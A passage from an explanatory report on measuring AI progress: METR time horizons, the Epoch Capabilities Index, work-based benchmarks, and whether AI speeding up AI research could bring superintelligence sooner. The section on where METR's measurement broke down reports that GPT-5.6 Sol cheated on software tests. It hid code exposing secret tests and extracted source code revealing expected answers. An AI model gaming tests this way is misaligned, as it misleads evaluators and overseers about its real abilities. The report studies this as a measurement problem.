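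| Intuitive physics | The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether videos were physically plausible | Guessing whether a stack of boxes will fall | Probably ordinary engineering, though LeCun expects to need more |
| Sense of location | GPT-5 scored 59.7% on a navigation test, below the human average | Giving directions inside a building | Ordinary engineering |
| Accurate recall | GPT-5 gave made-up answers to more than 30% of a set of factual questions | Answering legal questions without looking anything up | Ordinary engineering |

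Comparing related tests can also show where a failure comes from. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as text instead of images. The logic was the same in both formats, so the models' difficulty was mostly with vision. A developer who knew only that the models had failed might have tried to improve their reasoning instead.

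Burnell and colleagues caution that researchers have not yet established how weaknesses in each faculty affect real work. A model might use a tool to get around a weakness, or fail for a reason that isn't on the list. So companies still need to test an AI on the work they plan to give it, and the profile is most useful for explaining the results.

From these gaps, Khoja estimates a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. The threshold is sensible because it requires more than half the points in every ability, while a model could score 90 with a zero in one of them. A simple extrapolation gives a similar date. Scores rose 30 points in the 29 months leading up to GPT-5, and at that rate the remaining 43 would take until about January 2029. But none of that gain came from storing memories,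 and the extrapolation doesn't account for how long a breakthrough might take.

### A scale that ends at human level

Even if a model reached 100 percent, the score wouldn't measure how close it was to superintelligence. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025. One of the sample questions asks for the value of k that makes the area under kxe^(−2x), from zero to infinity, equal to 1 (the answer is 4). A later model that could prove important new theorems couldn't score any higher in mathematics.

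The limit also hides abilities that are already superhuman. Khoja and Hiscott note that GPT-5 knew far more than any person and read and wrote much faster than people do. It still scored 9 out of 10 for knowledge, losing a point on culture, and 3 out of 10 for speed, with no extra credit for reading faster than people.

Percentiles also can't show how far an AI exceeds the best person. Suppose the best person in a sample solves 80 problems out of 100. An AI that solves 81 and an AI that solves all 100 would both get the highest rank. Harder problems would separate the two AIs, but once nobody in the sample can solve any of those problems, comparing the AIs with people adds no information.

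The human standard also compares AI with individual people. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude the combined knowledge and skill of all educated people from it and define superintelligence separately. Genewein and colleagues use large, well-organised groups of experts as the bar for superintelligence. A system could outperform every adult in Google DeepMind's sample at every task and still do worse than a good university.

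Chess ratings have no human ceiling because they depend on who beats whom, so they still worked after computers overtook Magnus Carlsen. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, has no maximum score either. Such scales can show that one superhuman system is better than another. But nobody knows what score a superintelligence would get, so the scales can't measure how far current AI is from superintelligence.

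Dangerous abilities also need their own tests. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a virus that could cause a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids or banks. They say either could arrive before or after AGI.

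## Whether longer tasks carry over to real work

A list of separate abilities doesn't show whether an AI can combine them for hours while staying on task. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human.

On METR's tests, the time horizon of the best models grew from a few minutes in 2023 to at least 16 hours in 2026. AI's effect on finished work has been much smaller. If the tests measure ability accurately, the difference is mostly because finished work takes time to reflect that ability. But if they leave out much of what makes work hard, AI is further from general intelligence than the horizons suggest.

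### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. A simple one, such as training a classifier, takes a person about 45 minutes. METR's procedure has four steps:

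1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. They have about five years' relevant experience on average. For some tasks METR has to rely on an expert's estimate instead.
2. The model attempts each task several times, currently six, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
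4. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

If t is the time a person needs and h is the 50 percent horizon, the curve is

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. For an 80 percent chance, (t/h)^k has to be 1/4, so the 80 percent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k).

GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures that the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on. These two points give k ≈ 0.81, from which the rest of the curve follows:

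| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 80 percent horizon is so much shorter because success falls gradually as tasks get longer. GPT-5's failure rate drops from 50 to 20 percent only when tasks are less than a fifth as long. If the same curve held at higher success rates, its 99 percent horizon would be about half a minute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99 percent figures, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

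A model with a 50 percent horizon of a given length may reliably succeed at some tasks of that length and reliably fail at others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, so it also doesn't show how long an AI can work unattended. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A developer can't reach a long horizon by combining short jobs, either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

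### From four minutes to at least sixteen hours

The first four figures in the table come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | Date | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
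| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.7 months. That is faster than the trend since 2019, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put at a doubling about every seven months, though it noted that the pace might have picked up since 2024.

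METR has revised these figures more than once. GPT-5's horizon is now about 3 hours, up from 2 hours 17 minutes, because METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut is only about a third of a doubling, so it hardly affects the trend.

Another problem is that the same proportional increase in task length may not bring the same increase in difficulty at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,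 though both are tenfold increases.

This makes the progress from GPT-4 to o1 look less impressive, because most of it fell within the easy stretch. But it doesn't account for the further 18-fold growth in the horizon between o1 and Opus 4.6, which came in a range where Fithian found that difficulty does rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

### Where the measurement broke down

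METR measures a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model fails half the time. This requires tasks that the model fails, and METR was running out of them. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but even the enlarged set was nearly saturated by its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Opus 4.6's horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein said that calling the estimate "extremely noisy" was meant literally. Only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

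In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code that exposed the secret tests in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

The estimated horizon is longer if those runs count as successes than if they count as failures. According to The Decoder, it ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how they were counted. The difference is more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR didn't consider any of the estimates a reliable measure of Sol's ability, though it believed the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

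There is no clean way to score a run in which the model cheats. If the aim is to measure useful work, it makes sense to count the run as a failure, because an employer wouldn't accept a program that passes its tests by reading the answers. But the model might have been able to do the task without cheating, and in that case counting the run as a failure understates its ability.

METR has since moved towards other kinds of test. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) assessed it on five tasks. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

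On 20 November, METR published a larger update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in their title that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*, describes much longer tasks than before and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

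In one of the new tasks, models had to design an AI evaluation, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation task was judged by a demanding standard, because METR's staff are specialists, and many good programmers would probably fail it too. Still, the original time horizon wasn't built to detect when a model can do a day's programming but can't design a useful evaluation.

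### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's measure depends on one set of tasks, whereas the research organisation Epoch AI bases its Capabilities Index on many benchmarks. The statistical idea comes from school testing. Each model has an ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness by fitting all the published scores at once. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with an ability of 140 should then score about 12 percent, one at 150 should score 50 percent, and one at 160 should score 88 percent. Epoch AI can compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took. The scale has no upper limit, because harder benchmarks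 can be used to distinguish the best models once they all score close to 100 percent on an existing one.

According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 ten months later, a rate of about 15 points a year.

Small differences in index scores mean little. The 90 percent intervals for Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro (159.0 to 164.9) overlap so much that the scores don't show which model is better. Another edition of Epoch AI's figures puts Fable 5 at 161.0.

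A point has no fixed meaning in human terms either. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models. It could have set them at 0 and 1 without changing any ranking, so a model that scores 162.5 is not "8 percent better" than one that scores 150. No score on the scale marks the level of an ordinary person.

Linking points to time horizons is one way to give them meaning. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to the pace METR measured.

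Both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR similarly warned that Anthropic's internal index might exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

### Tests of finished work

Other benchmarks use work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tested models on writing documents from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. Experienced professionals compared each one with a human expert's version without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half the comparisons.

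A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The best agent's work met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six.

Both results are from 2025, so they are a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 would score. Comparing them is still informative because the two benchmarks tested AI systems of the same generation. Many of the freelance projects needed video, sound or 3D models, which language models handle less well than text, and a single corrupt file could make a project fail. GDPval tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files, and each required one document at the end.

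Current models still do poorly on a more recent benchmark. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in eleven valuable fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology, and in November the best model scored 12 percent. The score is low partly because Kan and colleagues set out to build a test that would challenge the best models, so it doesn't mean that AI can do 12 percent of the work in these fields.

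Scores on benchmarks of ordinary computer use have risen much faster. WebArena has agents carry out errands on working websites. According to Zhu and Cai, the best GPT-4 agent in the original study completed 14 percent of the tasks, compared with 78 percent for people. OSWorld started with a similar gap, which agents have since nearly closed. On both benchmarks, software can check whether the computer ended up in the right state.

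Besides benchmarks, economists can measure what people produce with AI's help. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

These two numbers can both be right even if the AI's code is perfectly good. Suppose writing code makes up 36 percent of the work behind a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77 of the original time, so a team could release about 30 percent more. The example is invented, and more activity isn't quite the same as faster work, but it shows how a large gain in one step can produce a modest gain overall. For releases to increase as much as coding speed, deciding what to build, reviewing the code and dealing with users would all have to speed up too.

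### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that firms adopt new tools slowly. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's tests won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. This is probably right, and it helps explain why AI's economic effects have been modest. But slow adoption can't explain a low score on the Remote Labor Index or GDPx, where the AI does the job without any firm having to adopt it.

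AI companies' internal work is an even better check on whether longer tasks carry over, because hardly anyone is keener to use AI. Naam reports that AI reached 80 percent success only on internal tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's chart, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview reaches 80 percent success on tasks of four hours.

Part of that difference comes from whose working time is measured. METR's two-hour tasks would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, but someone who knows the project might need far less. Naam puts the effect at up to tenfold. He also estimates that the index implies horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, so after a tenfold correction they would still be about three or four times as long.

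Reliability matters more to a business than a 50 percent score suggests, but an unreliable AI can still save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a person needs T minutes for a task, the AI succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c minutes. Trying the AI first and redoing its failures by hand takes c + (1 − p)T minutes on average, which saves time only if c is less than pT. For a two-hour task with a 50 percent chance of success, checking must take less than an hour. A programmer with good automated tests might need five minutes, while a lawyer checking a long contract for omissions might need most of the two hours.

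The calculation also assumes that the checker catches every mistake and that failed attempts do no damage. In a list of differences between METR's tasks and real ones, Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that few of METR's tasks punish mistakes. The tasks also involve no other people or agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes this list and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. That objection casts more doubt on the length of the horizons than on their growth. If everyone METR timed had taken twice as long as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same.

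Unclear goals are harder to correct for. Lee points out that people in a real workplace may not know at first what needs doing, that the goal can change halfway through, and that colleagues can disagree about whether the finished work is any good. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole rather than a program scoring it. For example, a software project's maintainers might refuse a patch that passes every test.

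Benchmarks need answers that someone can score quickly, so they tend to leave out work whose goals are unclear, or whose quality is disputed or takes months to emerge. Developers face the same difficulty when they train models by reinforcement learning. This method rewards successful attempts, so it suits coding better than choosing a research direction. Developers therefore train models most on the kinds of task that benchmarks measure best. Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations.

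Of the four explanations, the choice of easily scored tasks seems the most important for judging how far AI is from general intelligence. It explains the weak results on METR's new judgement tasks, which slow adoption can't explain, and it fits the rapid progress on OSWorld. Reliability probably matters more for how soon businesses feel the effects.

AI may still become capable of messy work, but later than other kinds of work, since METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. Naam disputes that the delay is constant, because OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. Agents can evidently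 get much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at shorter ones.

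## Whether AI doing AI research shortens the distance

The tasks in OpenAI's figures were AI research tasks, so agents' progress on them matters beyond OpenAI's own productivity. If AI speeds up AI research, the remaining distance to superintelligence will shrink faster than it has so far.

Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at today's pace of progress. If the pace instead doubles every year, it will take about three years. Two people can therefore agree on exactly what current systems can do and still disagree by seven years about when superintelligence will arrive.

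Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats disagreement over the size of the speed-up from AI as something evidence could settle. The writer would expect advanced AI much sooner if the speed-up proved much larger than expected, and guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect it later if the speed-up proved much smaller.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself but doubts that this help is strong enough to set off a runaway process. Some people call any such help recursive self-improvement, while others keep the term for AI that improves itself without people. To avoid this confusion, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI would keep improving faster and faster even if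 companies stopped adding researchers and computing power.

### The feedback condition

Better AI can do more research, which produces better AI. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Progress keeps accelerating by itself only if the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty.

Cunningham and colleagues express this with three quantities:

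- A is algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model to a given level.
- Ȧ is how much A improves in a given period.
- C is how capable the AI is.

They connect these with elasticities. The elasticity ε(Y, X) is the percentage by which Y rises when X rises by 1 percent and everything else stays the same. Acceleration is self-sustaining when

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

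The sum has to exceed 1 because the growth rate of A is Ȧ/A. If A rises by 1 percent, the growth rate falls if Ȧ rises by only 0.6 percent and increases if Ȧ rises by 1.2 percent.

The first term is the direct effect of past progress on new progress, leaving out any help from better AI. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to computer chips, which is why sustaining Moore's law takes ever more researchers. The second term is the feedback loop through AI. It is the product of two effects, that of better algorithms on AI's capability and that of AI's capability on the speed of finding improvements. If either effect is close to zero, the loop adds almost nothing to progress.

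Meeting the condition once doesn't guarantee endless acceleration, because the elasticities can change. Even endless acceleration need not be an "intelligence explosion", which Cunningham and colleagues define as AI becoming infinitely capable in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that an explosion would also require the time for one trip around the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If the first generation of AI took 12 months to build and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many generations would fit into 24 months. If no generation could take less than a month, perhaps because of training time, at most 12 could fit into any later year, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

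### How strong the loop is

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI agents and the computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort (R). They then rearrange the condition as

[ε(Ȧ, R)/(1 − ε(Ȧ, A))] × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first factor is the return to research, estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about ln 3/ln 3 = 1.

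The last factor is how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that better algorithms help as much as more computing power does, and each 2.7-fold increase in computing power goes with about 6.5 more points on the index, so the factor is 6.5.

There is almost no direct evidence on the middle factor, which is how much one more point on the index adds to research effort. For the three factors to multiply to about 1, each point would have to add at least 15 percent, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1.

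If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, AI gains about 7 points. If each point raises research effort by 15 percent, 7 points compound to roughly triple it. That is the increase it has taken to triple efficiency again the next year. AI would then supply the growth in effort that companies have so far got by hiring people and buying chips.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported being four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough.

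In their formula, 9 percent gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and mention a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains were accurate over the same 16 points, the loop's strength would be only about 0.14 to 0.28. This is closer to Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself.

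An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the first 8 points had added nothing and the last 8 had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19 percent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the returns are rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

In a note for METR (2026), staff members Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for showing which missing number matters most. AI companies could help supply that number by publishing how much they spend on AI agents for research, compared with staff and experiments.

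### What the companies count

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far AI could automate each one, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

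According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic calculated these figures from internal records, including Slack messages.

The increase is very fast, but the share of work Claude leads doesn't directly measure how much faster research gets done. If Claude's 26 percent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people still have to supervise the work it leads.

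OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

Agents' hours are a poor measure of results, since an agent can spend all night on a bad idea. Of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed someone to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than its measures of agent use.

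Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports direct tests. On a task to speed up the code that trains an AI model, Claude's speed-up rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, AI systems went from a success rate of about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. Both tests have a clear goal and a result that a computer can check. The size of a speed-up also depends on how slow the original code was, and a company has presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from its own training code.

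The companies produced the index, the intern announcement and the training-code result themselves. They know their own work best but also choose what to count. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on in an earlier risk report, partly for its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

### When one part gets faster

When only coding gets faster, the rest of the work can still hold back software releases, and the same limit applies to research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. That part now takes 8 days, but the other 20 days don't change, so the project takes 28 days and is about 3.6 times as fast overall.

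The unchanged work now takes up 71 percent of the time, so speeding it up matters much more than before. If AI made the accelerated work a hundred times as fast as it was originally, the whole project would be only 4.8 times as fast. If AI instead kept the accelerated work at its current speed and made the unchanged work twice as fast, the project would be 5.6 times as fast as it was originally.

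At Anthropic, Claude writes so much code that human review has already become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AI can also relieve some bottlenecks. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

Experiments may be a harder bottleneck to remove, because a faster researcher still has to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If agents produced ten times as many ideas, a company without more chips would have to run smaller experiments or choose better among them. It therefore matters how well small experiments can stand in for large ones, and the evidence on that is inconclusive.

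### METR's review of Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall effect comes from an outside review by METR, which examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. In a report published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is highly uncertain, with Infobae giving a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

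METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help.

The estimate of Anthropic's speed-up has grown as more models have been added to the data. It was 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure on Anthropic's own capability index was 1.9, partly because it included unreleased models. Based on public models alone, one could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a jump at Mythos. That would fit Epoch AI's public index, which has risen steadily since late 2024. So the case for a doubling depends partly on models that outsiders can't test.

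Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. The concern about rivals is plausible, but withholding the details leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

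METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic had mixed interests when it invited the review, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down.

In informal polls, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave this figure, the most dramatic in its report, little weight because people answered quickly and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company to the same degree. METR also warned that progress before October 2025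 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

A doubled pace doesn't by itself show that the loop can sustain itself. If the loop's strength is 0.5, a 1 percent gain from people and chips leads to another 0.5 percent through AI's help, then 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. A loop well below the threshold can therefore eventually double the rate of progress, but the pace would fall if companies stopped adding researchers and chips.

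METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the review and it has little confidence in this conclusion. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. Both findings can hold as long as companies can keep raising their spending.

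### Research without a known answer

METR's interviews suggested that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. To do AI research without people, AI would also need to choose good questions and make progress on them.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave leading AI agents the central question of a good paper, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power. The paper was still unpublished, so no agent could have read the answer. The researchers who wrote it then graded the result.

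Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on either research question, and the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. This is better evidence about research than a coding test, because the agents had to decide what would count as an answer. But two papers are a very small sample, and the original researchers may have been hard on any approach that differed from their own. The agents also had six days, much less time than most researchers get.

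Agents can struggle even with a clear goal if people have already found the easy improvements. METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR estimated that a further 1 percent speed-up took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. The contestants it interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

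METR then had six models start from the 78th record, with up to $10,000 to spend. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. This result and Claude's 52-fold speed-up could easily both be right, because code that is already much faster leaves fewer easy improvements.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that does AI research to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot with short arms can quickly clear the lower branches, but more hours won't help it reach the top. By this analogy, each new model brings a burst of improvements that soon runs out, and lasting acceleration requires each model to make much harder improvements than the last one could.

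The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI doing AI research to shorten the distance. He points out that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that three years later they were solving famous mathematical problems. He thinks AI research is similar to mathematics in that great persistence can produce many results people have missed. He may well be right about training speed, which is easy to measure. The comparison is weaker for a new way of training a very large model, because a computer can check a proof using only the proof itself, while a large training run can cost a great deal and still leave people arguing about why it worked.

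Some evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic was testing its own models, and the test covered choosing the next step in a project, which is easier than choosing the project. Still, the weakness that Kirgis and colleagues found in July 2026 may not last long.

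### Faster progress at what?

Suppose the loop does become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might still accelerate only some of AI's abilities. They separate C₁, the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms, from C₂, the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The condition for the loop then becomes

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) > 1

The broad abilities, C₂, don't appear in it. AI could become very good at cutting the cost of training models, and at other work whose results are easy to check, while improving much more slowly at running a building site. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. METR's doubling is compatible with a narrow acceleration, because it applies to well-specified tasks.

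Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how people who expect a fast takeoff think AI could overcome a shortage of data. AI would first automate software research, where it can generate its own practice problems and check the answers. Within months, it would discover a way of learning that needs as little data as people do. It could then learn other fields from a small number of real examples, so progress would speed up in those fields too.

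This account depends mostly on the second step. Without such a method, AI will still need large amounts of data from places like hospitals and building sites, and better code does little to speed up collecting it. If AI does find one, especially one that lets models keep learning while in use, that would remove one of the sceptics' main reasons for thinking that general intelligence is far away. Cunningham and colleagues think even a system that optimises only for benchmark scores could find one, but nobody has a good way to estimate how likely this is.

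## How the disagreements change the expected timing of risk

Published forecasts for AI that can do nearly all human work run from 2027 to 2098. The forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, and they mean different things by "nearly all human work". Even people who use the same measurements can forecast dates more than a year apart.

### One trend, several dates

Suppose someone wants to know when AI will be able to do a software task that takes a skilled person a working month, or 167 hours. If the current time horizon is h hours and it doubles every d months, the wait in months is

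d × log₂(167/h)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Since 167/12 ≈ 13.9 and log₂ 13.9 ≈ 3.8, the horizon has to double 3.8 times. At four months a doubling, that takes about 15 months, which gives May 2027. Other reasonable choices give other dates:

| Starting point | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% success, February 2026 | 89 days | 3.8 | January 2027 |
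| The same | 4 months | 3.8 | May 2027 |
| The same | 196 days | 3.8 | February 2028 |
| 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success, May 2026 | 4 months | 5.7 | April 2028 |
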